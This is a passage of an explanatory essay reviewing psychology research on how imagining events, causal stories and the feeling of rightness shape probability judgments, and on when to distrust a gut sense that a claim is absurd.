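Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ.

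Some students had to explain the result as well as imagine it, but explaining it had no additional effect. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build causal connections to it. Carroll concluded that imagining the event is enough to make it seem more likely.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that these events could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, so the effect extended to behavior.

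Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that to imagine an outcome, people temporarily suppose that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. As they do, they look for evidence that bears on that outcome and neglect the alternatives. Koehler thinks this raises their confidence more than ease of imagining does. If this is right, anything that makes people temporarily treat a claim as true should make them more confident in it.

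*Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) also suggests that ease is an incomplete explanation. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into cues for imagined encounters. A student might have imagined a pleasant encounter with a certain friend at a baseball stadium, involving a mobile phone. On the final day, the students imagined some encounters once and others four times, then rated each from 1 to 5.

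| Kind of encounter | Plausibility: once → four times | Ease of imagining: once → four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 → 2.81 | 3.04 → 4.02 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 → 2.77 | 3.04 → 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 → 2.79 | 3.04 → 3.77 |

Neutral encounters became much easier to imagine, but the small rise in their plausibility could be due to chance. If only ease mattered, their plausibility should have risen about three quarters as much as that of the other encounters. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger rises in ease, detail and, above all, emotional arousal. With 30 people, and with different encounters in the two conditions, these correlations can't show which of the three was responsible.

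Safety officials can use this effect. Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication*, gave 314 farmers at a state fair a leaflet about small loading machines. Some read about a worker who died after backing over a wall without a seat belt. Others read the same story with themselves as the victim and an instruction to imagine it. Imagining the accident influenced how much at risk farmers felt, partly through how easily they could picture it. However, the second version also said "you" instead of "he", so the instruction to imagine may not explain the whole effect.

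### When imagining is difficult

In most of these experiments people could easily imagine the outcome. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when the outcome is hard to imagine. They told students about an invented disease. Some were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Students who imagined having the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who only read about them.

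This is the best evidence that ease matters in its own right, because both groups did the same task and their judgments moved in opposite directions. Koehler's account can explain it only if people who suppose they have the disease, and then can't fit that with anything they know, treat the failure as evidence that they won't get it. Either way, the difficulty was a poor guide to the risk. An inflamed liver is hard to imagine because people can't feel their livers, but that doesn't make the disease rarer.

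How easily people can imagine an outcome also affects how they treat a probability they are given. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. The jurors gave more weight to the defence that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. For instance, a one in 100,000 chance of a match brings nobody to mind, but in a city of a million people, about ten others would match.

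### Causes against figures

People can also neglect statistics when a causal story makes the link between two things easy or hard to see. In *Non-Bayesian Inference*, Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) told students in Toulouse that sleep quality, muscle tone and magnesium in the blood tend to go together. All three were high in 40% of people and low in another 40%, and the remaining 20% were mixed. The students then learned that Mary sleeps well and estimated the chance that she has good muscle tone.

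If the mixed cases are spread evenly, half of all people sleep well, and 43.3% both sleep well and have good muscle tone. So about 87% of people who sleep well have good muscle tone (43.3 ÷ 50).

All the students saw the same figures but were given different causal explanations. In the first, good sleep raised magnesium, which improved muscle tone. In the second, good muscle tone raised magnesium, which improved sleep. In the third, magnesium improved both. The students' estimates were highest with the first explanation, lower with the second and lowest with the third. Most of the averages were between 50% and 60%.

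A student who trusted the diagram more than the raw figures could reasonably have given less than 87%. Each arrow holds about 87% of the time, so going from sleep to magnesium to muscle tone gives roughly 77%. But the answer is 77% for all three diagrams, and nothing in the figures justifies a lower estimate when magnesium is the common cause. Bes and colleagues suggest that people found that case harder to explain because they had to reason back from sleep to magnesium and then forward to muscle tone.

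In a third experiment, students saw either 5 or 60 individual cases. Seeing 60 should have brought their estimates closer to the data, but it made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that data may shape people's beliefs about causes, but that those beliefs then determine the judgment. That is a strong conclusion, given that the experiments never varied the correlation and so can't show whether a weaker one would have lowered the estimates. The students may also have misunderstood the question. Anyone who estimated the share of all people with both good sleep and good muscle tone would have arrived at 43%.

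### A better story with a smaller chance

Tversky and Kahneman's students judged a murder more probable when a motive was added, and experts make the same error in their own field. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a study that Tversky and Kahneman ran with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although adding an event can't raise the probability.

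People judged it more likely that a randomly chosen man had suffered a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had suffered a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this error the conjunction fallacy. Age helps explain the heart attack, and later work found that the error grows as the causal connection gets stronger.

Each analyst answered only one question, so none gave contradictory answers. Those who considered the suspension alone may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and so may have put the chance too low. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the result doesn't show which group was further from the truth.

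Longer stories make the problem worse. Suppose an outcome depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. A listener who checks the steps one at a time finds each of them likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Kahneman and Tversky noticed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A person who judges this way would put the chance of the whole sequence near 80%.

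People can also underestimate the chance of an event that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. Someone planning a house renovation may see no particular reason to expect a delay. But if 50 independent problems each have a 1% chance of delaying it, the chance of at least one delay is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky thought this made plans too optimistic, since each step of a plan looks plausible and a surprise that could ruin it is hard to picture. They also expected people to favour scenarios with dramatic turning points and to underestimate outcomes that come about slowly.

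So the 33% is the chance of reaching the outcome by one route, and the outcome itself is more likely if there are other routes. A detailed scenario can be a good reason to raise an estimate of the outcome if the listener hadn't thought of that route before, but it is never a reason to think the scenario more likely than the outcome alone.

### Unpacking an event

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the longer description usually gets a higher probability because it reminds people of cases they would have overlooked. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking.

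In the theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is its share of the total:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose that for one person "accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause of death" has 6. She will put the chance that a death is accidental at 2/8, or 25%. If listing types of accident raises its support to 4, her estimate rises to 4/10, or 40%. If listing the other causes, such as cancer and heart disease, instead raises their support to 10, her estimate falls to 2/12, or about 17%. If both are listed, her estimate is 4/14, or about 29%. Her estimate changes even though she has learned nothing new about how people die.

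Unpacking also explains why separate estimates can add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and each has a support of 3. When a detective considers one suspect, she groups the other two as "somebody else", which might have a support of 4 instead of 6. She then puts the suspect's probability of guilt at 3/7, or 43%. If she does this for each suspect, her estimates total 129%.

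How much a list of possibilities raises an event's judged likelihood depends on what is listed. Rottenstreich and Tversky compared "homicide" with "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" and with "daytime homicide or nighttime homicide". Listing who did the killing raised the judged likelihood more than listing the time of day, perhaps because different kinds of killer bring to mind different reasons for a killing and times of day do not. Judgments are more consistent when people estimate frequencies, such as how many deaths in a hundred are accidents, than when they estimate probabilities.

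Whether unpacking improves a judgment depends on how the initial estimate compares with the true figure. If accidents really caused 40% of the deaths in the example, the list would have corrected an underestimate. If they caused 25%, it would have created an overestimate, and the woman would feel equally well informed in either case. She can partly protect herself by unpacking the alternatives too. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas found that people who imagined many competing scenarios for an outcome gave a lower probability to the one they had been asked about.

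The formula is only approximately right. It implies that when there are just two possibilities, their judged probabilities always add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them. The finding about unpacking doesn't depend on that part of the formula.

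### Calling the improbable impossible

People who can't imagine how an event could happen may judge it impossible, not just unlikely. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged four to eight, and some adults, whether strange events could happen in real life. Everyone agreed that nobody can walk through a wall. But young children also tended to say that nobody could find an alligator under a bed, which adults recognised as very improbable but possible. Shtulman and Carey argue that children mistake their failure to imagine how an event could happen for evidence that it can't.

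Adults outgrow this for alligators, since they can think of an escaped pet, but they are less sure about unfamiliar matters. When Shtulman later asked adults about things like reviving an extinct species, some said it would never be possible and others said it would.

An adult who calls an event impossible may likewise know a fact that rules it out, as with the solid wall, or may only have failed to think of a way it could happen. One way to find out is to ask her what would prevent the event.

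### What ease of imagining is evidence of

In *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are "easy to imagine". A newspaper-style forecast had used the phrase about the future of American politics, and the writer Will Wilkinson had objected that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War.

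Most of the experiments can't answer Hanson's question, because they compare people's estimates with one another and not with what happened. Carter won in 1976, so the students who imagined his victory ended up closer to the result than those who imagined Ford's, but only by luck, since the experimenter had assigned them the candidate. A few studies do measure accuracy. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study by Sinclair and colleagues in which people judged the risks of the pandemic better after pairing the facts with imagined consequences, though the imagining depended on having those facts.

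A reader who replied to Hanson treated the two directions separately. Someone who argues from "I can't imagine it" is relying on a failed search, which has the same limits as a failed search for a causal route.

Before judging an outcome likely because it is easy to imagine, a person has to ask where the image came from. Someone who can easily picture a shark attack has probably watched one in a film, and directors choose shark attacks because they frighten audiences, not because they are common. One reader thought this reasoning usually fails when the image comes from fiction or from a source that selects what it shows, such as television news, and advised special care when people can't identify the source. Ease of imagining is a reliable cue to likelihood only when the examples a person remembers resemble what actually happens. A nurse's memory of her own ward meets this condition because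 she has seen patients fall on the way to the bathroom and has also seen how many get there safely.

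## The feeling that a first answer is right

Thompson (2010), in *Instinct vs Reason*, argues that an intuition has two parts, the answer itself and a judgment of how right it feels, and that the second part determines how likely a person is to reconsider. Two people may both fail to picture how an outcome could come about and both think "that won't happen", but one drops the subject while the other feels uneasy and thinks again. Their intuitive answer was the same, so it can't explain why only one of them went on to deliberate.

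### Answering the same problem twice

Psychologists study this feeling with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The correct answer is 5 cents. In *Meta-Reasoning*, a review of how people keep track of their own reasoning, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) point out that most people can find the right answer but miss it because they don't take the time to reconsider.

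In the two-response method, people give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a second answer. Researchers treat this rethinking time, and any change of answer, as signs of deliberation. To make sure the first answer is the first that came to mind, they ask people to confirm that it was, and often set a deadline or make them memorise something at the same time. According to Ackerman and Thompson, there is good evidence that giving a quick answer first does not alter the final one.

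Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used this method in 2011 with four kinds of problem, each in a separate experiment. Sixty people judged conditional inferences, 48 judged a three-term version of these, 128 solved base-rate problems and 64 judged syllogisms.

In a typical conditional problem, anyone who "glebs" is "brandup", a certain person is brandup, and the question is whether that person glebs. Nobody can tell, because people who don't gleb might be brandup too. In a typical base-rate problem, a group is made up of 995 librarians and 5 high school students, and a member called M is loud. Many people guess that M is a student, but if M is a random member of the group, that is the better guess only if loudness is more than 199 times as common among students as among librarians. A typical syllogism has the premises that everything made of wood can be used as fuel and that trees can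 be used as fuel, and the conclusion that trees are made of wood. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

In all four experiments, the less right a first answer felt, the longer people spent on the second one and the more often they changed their answer. The feeling was stronger when the first answer had come quickly. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, again found that speed predicted the feeling for conditional and base-rate problems. Wang and Thompson, in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, report that a strong feeling also went with less rethinking in other tasks, including Wason's selection task.

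In the selection task, an answer can come quickly for a bad reason. People see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and say which cards they would turn over to test it. Many choose the A and the 3, which the rule mentions, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. In a version where 104 participants decided about one card at a time, they chose the cards named in the rule faster than they gave other answers, felt surer of those choices and spent less time reconsidering them.

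These results are correlations, so they don't prove that the feeling controls how long people think. An easy problem could produce a quick answer, a strong feeling and a short second look even if the feeling had no influence. The evidence linking speed to the feeling is better. Topolinski and Reber showed people anagrams, equations and word puzzles, each followed by a possible solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. People accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solutions appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300. The experimenters set the delay, so the difficulty of the puzzles can't explain this result.

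### Monitoring and control

Ackerman and Thompson treat the feeling of rightness as one part of a larger system that monitors and controls thinking. They compare this system to a thermostat, which registers a room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Monitoring means assessing how well one's thinking is going, and control means starting, stopping or changing it in response. For example, a visitor to Paris who has memorised where to change trains may feel unsure of the station's name and so take the map with her.

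People monitor their reasoning at several points. Before starting on a problem, they judge whether it can be solved and whether they can solve it, and they are reluctant to put in effort if they expect to fail. The feeling of rightness comes with the first answer. If they go on, they feel more or less confident in each new answer they consider. If they give up, they judge again whether the problem could be solved.

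Confidence usually rises as people work on a problem, but the confidence they require before answering falls. In Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, people at first give only answers they are sure of, and later accept ones they are less sure of. Some eventually give answers they are only 20% confident in, even when they could have said "I don't know". So a person who has thought for a long time isn't necessarily surer of her conclusion than one who answered at once.

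Ackerman and Thompson give three reasons why someone might stay with 10 cents for the ball. The answer may feel so right that she sees no need to check it. It may feel only fairly right, but that is enough for her. Or she may not care much about getting it correct. Evidence from five experiments suggests that the last reason matters. The 5,908 participants solved puzzles of this kind twice. They were more likely to correct a mistake if they had feedback on their answers or a reward for correcting it, and less likely if correcting it had a cost.

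Confidence also affects what people do after they stop thinking. In studies that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people chose whether to act on their answers, for example by submitting them for marking or by treating a patient for an invented disease. Confident people acted on their answers whether or not the answers were accurate.

### How far the feeling tracks accuracy

The feeling of rightness can be no more accurate than the cues behind it, and some of these are misleading. Ackerman and Thompson give the example of two anagrams of "whine". People expect HIWEN to be easier to solve than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but HIWEN is harder. People are also more confident when they reason about familiar material, even though it can make their logic worse by leading them to use what they know about the subject.

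But the feeling is somewhat informative. People feel less sure of their answers to problems that suggest two conflicting answers than to problems that suggest only one, and they do make more mistakes on the first kind. In some experiments, people also felt more strongly that they had made an error after a wrong answer than after a right one. They had no chance to correct themselves, so these experiments can't show whether the sense of error would have made them think again.

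Psychologists assess confidence in two ways. Resolution is whether people feel surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, and calibration is whether their overall confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 95% sure of her right answers and 85% sure of her wrong ones has some resolution, but if most of her answers are wrong, she is poorly calibrated and would still act on nearly all of them.

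In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers* (2013), Mata, Ferreira and Sherman gave the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles to 75 students in Lisbon, who rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. Students who gave the tempting wrong answer to all three had an average confidence of 7.30, while those who got all three right averaged 8.70. Students who gave some answers of each kind were surer of the right ones (8.30) than of the wrong ones (7.07). Students were therefore more confident when they were right, but their confidence in wrong answers was still much closer to "very confident" than to "not at all confident".

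### People who never got past their first answer

Mata and colleagues had already given the same three puzzles to 86 students in Indiana and asked them to assess themselves. The table compares the 29 students who gave the tempting answer every time with the 14 who gave the right answer every time.

| | Tempting answer each time | Right answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Problems they thought they had solved, out of 3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
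| Percentile at which they ranked themselves | 68 | 88 |
| Middle of their group's actual range | 20 | 91 |
| Share of others they thought had solved all three (actual share 19%) | 75% | 38% |
| Willing to bet on their answers | 66% | 93% |

In the hypothetical bet, students would win five dollars for each right answer and lose five for each wrong one. Two thirds of those who would have lost fifteen dollars said they would take the bet. They didn't rate the problems as reliably easier or harder than the other students did, so they got no warning from how hard the problems seemed.

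Some of this gap is unavoidable. A student with no right answers can't underestimate her score, and one with three can't overestimate it, so any errors will make the first look overconfident and the second modest. The students' guesses about other people are better evidence. For each problem, at least 96% of those who gave the tempting answer thought most others had given it too. They were right about the others, but apparently because they knew of no other answer, since they also thought most people had solved all three problems. Most of those who gave the right answer also guessed that others had given the tempting one, but knew it was wrong.

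Mata and colleagues conclude that people who go past their first answer know both answers and how tempting the wrong one is, while people who stop there know only one and so have no reason to think anyone would disagree. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* similarly predicts that people who consider only one response will assume that others respond the same way.

In a third study, 46 students solved base-rate problems. The description pointed to the smaller group in half of them, as with the loud librarian, and to the larger group in the other half. Students who went by the group sizes rated how well they had done compared with others at 1.43 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the description pointed to the smaller group, and at 0.43 when it pointed to the larger one. Those who always went by the description rated themselves at 0.04 for both. Only seven students went by the group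 sizes, and they were not significantly more confident than the rest, so the study is weak evidence on its own.

Mata and colleagues identified "deliberative" thinkers by their answers, assuming that anyone who said 5 cents had first thought of 10. Later two-response experiments have cast doubt on that assumption.

### Competing intuitions

In those experiments, people who gave the right answer when they had unlimited time had usually given it the first time. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses this finding to argue against the traditional account, in which intuition produces a tempting wrong answer and only deliberation can produce the correct one. He also cites an analysis by Lawson, Larrick and Soll of many classic puzzles, in which restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

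De Neys also argues that the traditional account is circular. It holds that people start to deliberate when their intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, but they can't have the deliberate answer unless they have already deliberated. He therefore proposes that both answers can be intuitions. Suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a red marble, and can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a large tray with 9 red in 100. The large tray is tempting because it has more red marbles. But she learned about fractions at school and has used them for years, so the better odds of the small tray (10% against 9%) may also come to mind without effort.

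In his model, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths, and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. She begins to deliberate when U rises above some threshold and stops when U falls back below it. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.6. If "large tray" has a strength of 0.9 and "small tray" 0.3, U is 0.4, so she feels a little doubt but chooses the large tray anyway. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9 and she thinks it over. If she has a single intuition of strength 0.8 with no rival, U is 0.2. If nothing comes to mind, U is 1 and she has to work out an answer.

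The main evidence comes from comparing these puzzles with versions that have no conflict, such as one where the large tray has 11 red marbles instead of 9. People who choose the large tray tend to be slower and less confident when it is the wrong choice, which suggests that they have some sense of the odds even when they ignore them. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports two experiments with the same pattern for base-rate problems, whichever answer people gave. When 103 people solved four kinds of problem by the two-response method, their first answers felt less right if the problem contained a conflict. This held for both high and low scorers on an intelligence test, but the difference was larger for the high scorers.

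People with high cognitive capacity may have better intuitions as well as more patience. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), when logic or statistics conflicted with belief, people with high capacity were better at judging by logic or statistics than by belief, even under a deadline, while people with low capacity were better at judging by belief.

Some studies that De Neys cites found no sign of conflict detection. He also concedes that nobody can rule out a little deliberation in the few seconds before a first answer, because the theory doesn't define where intuition ends. People might also be responding to superficial features that happen to go with the logical answer, without having any intuition about logic.

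### Feeling sure that something is wrong

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that De Neys has described one special case of the system that Ackerman and Thompson had already set out. His "uncertainty" is roughly the opposite of the feeling of rightness, and Thompson had already named conflicting answers as one thing that weakens that feeling. De Neys replies that a lack of fluency can't fully explain doubt, since something has to make the answer less fluent, and he thinks this has to be a rival intuition. A rival intuition doesn't seem necessary, because an answer can also come slowly when the person half remembers it, and De Neys's own formula gives high uncertainty for a single weak intuition.

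Newman and Thompson's sharper objection is that De Neys's model leaves out the feeling of certainty that something is wrong. In their example, most people asked whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana don't know the capital, which is Gaborone, but are sure that it isn't Edinburgh. Likewise, a firefighter may suddenly feel that something is wrong and everyone has to leave the building. They argue that such a feeling prompts action just as a strong feeling of rightness does, but that the model represents only degrees of uncertainty.

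De Neys replies that the model can represent this as an answer with very low strength, which makes uncertainty high and starts deliberation. His example is someone who knows that the capital of Australia is not Sydney and tries to remember what it is. This works when she has to name the capital, but if she only has to say whether Sydney is the capital, she already has her answer, "no". If "no" has a strength of 0.95 and "yes" 0.05, U is 0.1 and she stops thinking.

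The formula also needs revising for questions on which people have only weak intuitions. De Neys notes that it assigns the same uncertainty to two intuitions of strength 0.1 as to two of strength 0.9, and suggests multiplying U by both strengths so that weak conflicts matter less. But if there is no second intuition, its strength is 0, which makes the product 0. As it stands, the revised formula would mean that a person with one weak intuition, or none, feels no uncertainty and never starts to think.

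### Emotion as the trigger

Researchers also disagree about whether doubt has to be an emotion before it makes people think. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive feelings*, distinguish judgments people reach by explicitly reasoning about their own thinking from feelings that arise when they evaluate it automatically. The feeling of rightness is of the second kind. De Neys thinks people notice their uncertainty and can be upset by it, but don't need to be upset to start deliberating.

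In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning* (2025), Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue that theories of reasoning rely on feelings of rightness, error and uncertainty without fully treating them as emotions. They propose that emotion helps trigger deliberation. PsyPost's article on their work, *Why thinking hard feels bad*, contrasts this with the older idea of a quiet internal check on whether a thought seems correct.

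The proposal is plausible because deliberation takes effort, and an unpleasant feeling would give people a reason to make that effort. But doubt could be unpleasant without the unpleasantness causing deliberation. To test this, researchers would have to change the emotion without changing the uncertainty. For example, they could tell some people that a noise in the room tends to make everyone uneasy, so that they might attribute their discomfort to the noise. If these people felt as unsure of their first answers as people who weren't told this, but reconsidered them less often, the emotion would seem to matter in its own right.

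### From puzzles to "that is absurd"

These experiments used logic and probability puzzles, so applying their results to someone who hears a claim about the world and thinks "that is absurd" requires an inference. If the same processes are at work, "absurd" is her first answer to whether the claim is true, and the surer she feels of it, the less likely she is to reconsider. She may reconsider even less than the participants did, because they had to look at each problem a second time.

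How sure she feels would depend partly on how quickly she rejected the claim and on whether another answer competed with her "no". Suppose, in De Neys's model, that her "no" has a strength of 0.8. If she has never heard an argument for the claim, nothing opposes the "no", and her uncertainty is 0.2. If she has heard one often enough for "maybe" to come to mind with a strength of 0.5, her uncertainty is 0.7. The claim's truth is the same in both cases, so part of her certainty would reflect which arguments she has heard. If she resembles the students who knew only the tempting answer, she would also expect nearly everyone to agree with her, based on her own reaction rather than knowledge of their views.

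The puzzles are a poor guide to how often such a rejection is mistaken. Psychologists picked them because the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, whereas many claims that sound absurd are false, like the one about Edinburgh. The price of the ball is also easy to check by adding two numbers. Someone who thinks longer about a claim she can't check may spend the time finding reasons for the answer she already has, which De Neys lists among the normal uses of deliberation.

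## When to override a gut rejection, and what helps

A gut rejection means dismissing a claim on first hearing because it feels wrong, before examining the reasons for it. People couldn't get through a day without making them, and most are probably right. But how sure people feel is only loosely related to whether they are right, so deciding whether to trust a particular rejection requires better evidence than that feeling.

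### Where intuition earns trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors, while Klein had studied experts with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders.

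Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers asked them about specific cases and used their answers to list the signs they had relied on, including some that the medical literature had missed and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

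Long-term political forecasts fail the first condition, according to Kahneman and Klein. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, which goes a little beyond the evidence, since Tetlock's comparison shows only that experience hadn't helped. His finding does mean that an expert's gut rejection of such a forecast deserves no special weight.

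Skill is also narrower than people expect. Auditors can be good at judging whether customers will pay their bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Experts may feel just as sure about a related task they haven't learned, because trained and untrained intuitions feel the same.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. As an example of a wicked environment, they describe a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for detecting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts came true because he was infecting them with his hands.

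People often get little feedback on their gut rejections. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who drops a new process after a bad start and so never learns whether it would have worked. Someone who dismisses a claim may likewise never learn whether it was true. Suppose a woman accepts 50 claims and rejects 50, and is wrong about five in each group. She discovers all five wrong acceptances because she acts on those claims, but only one of the wrong rejections. It will seem to her that 10% of her acceptances and 2% of her rejections were mistakes, so she may become quicker to reject claims.

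### Three cases in which absurdity misleads

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described three cases in which a sense of absurdity misleads people. Scott Alexander quotes them in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*.

One reason to override a gut rejection is knowing a law that applies to the case. Most objects fall, so an object that rises by itself seems absurd, but anyone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon should rise has no reason to consult that impression. Yudkowsky also mentions the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913. He had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years. The prosecutors called this absurd, but engineers soon did it.

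In another case, a person ignores abstract evidence for a claim because the claim sounds absurd. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that extra spending on medicine brings no net benefit, which he thought studies supported. A reader may dispute the studies, but it would be a mistake to dismiss them just because medicine cures people.

In the remaining case, the everyday patterns behind the impression are changing. Yudkowsky argues that such patterns are unstable over fifty years or so, so the future usually seems absurd in advance. Hogarth and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a manager has learned to pick good applicants from a local university but doesn't notice when it lowers its admission standards. They also point out that change doesn't always ruin intuition, because people can learn regular changes, such as the seasons, from experience.

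Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". Readers objected that his examples were absurd-sounding predictions that had come true. Testing the claim would also require counting the ones that failed, and there were probably many more of those.

Gut rejections can sometimes be wrong and still be much better than saying "I don't know". Suppose that a person who calls a prediction absurd means that it has a 1% chance. One way to score forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, so that a higher score is better. If one of ten predictions she calls absurd comes true, she scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who says 50% every time, which amounts to "I don't know", scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Someone who says 10% every time scores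 about 0.039, so her rejections were too confident. She would have done worse than the person who said 50% only if more than about 15% of the predictions had come true.

The word "absurd" causes some of this disagreement, because it can mean either implausible or very improbable. Implausibility is usually some evidence against a claim, but it can't justify a probability of one in a thousand for an event decades away.

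Rejecting a claim because it violates a known law can still be a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as anyone knows, none of the 20th century's surprises violated the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. But one reader replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

### Where to stop asking

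Alexander wrote his post after a reader objected to his mockery of Neom, a Saudi building project. The plan was for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and he had dismissed it mainly by calling it absurd. He defends this by arguing that every argument ends in a judgment about what is absurd.

For example, a skeptic could calculate that Neom would cost ten times its budget. A supporter could reply that the Saudis might build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. The skeptic could study Saudi construction costs to rule that out, but he would still be assuming that the Saudis have no secret building technology. People need to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

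Alexander is right that the questions have to stop somewhere, but asking one or two more can replace an untrained intuition with a trained one. Few people have any experience of judging skyscrapers the length of Ireland. A construction engineer who has compared many bids, however, has a trained sense of whether one builder could be ten times cheaper than the rest.

Yudkowsky's cases help when somebody gives a person clear facts that contradict her impression. For a person thinking alone, Alexander offers "parts of a mediocre answer". One part is to record predictions with probabilities and see how often they come true. If events that she gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, she is dismissing claims too soon. Twenty predictions would almost certainly reveal an error that large, but smaller errors are harder to find. If 1% of her rejections are wrong, there is a 60% chance that she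 will find no mistake in 50 of them.

Alexander also suggests reconsidering a rejection when a trusted person asks, and occasionally investigating something that seems certain. These investigations would give people some of the feedback they otherwise don't get on the claims they reject. If many people did this, someone would eventually discover that something they felt certain about was wrong, and could tell the others.

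His last suggestion is to ask why the claim came up at all. If a lottery draws one number from a million, nobody has a reason to think about 282,058 in particular. If a witness says that this number won, and she is right 99% of the time with her mistakes spread evenly over the other numbers, its chance rises from one in a million to 99%. But if the speaker holds ticket 282,058, and one losing ticket holder in a hundred would falsely claim to have won, the chance is only about one in 10,000.

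Alexander applies this test to Neom by asking why the Saudi government would waste $500 billion on an absurd idea. He answers that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree. He admits that this comes close to dismissing a view by explaining why people hold it, a habit he dislikes. A motive makes someone's word weaker evidence, as it does for the ticket holder, but it doesn't affect any other evidence for the claim.

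### Checking a claim without believing it

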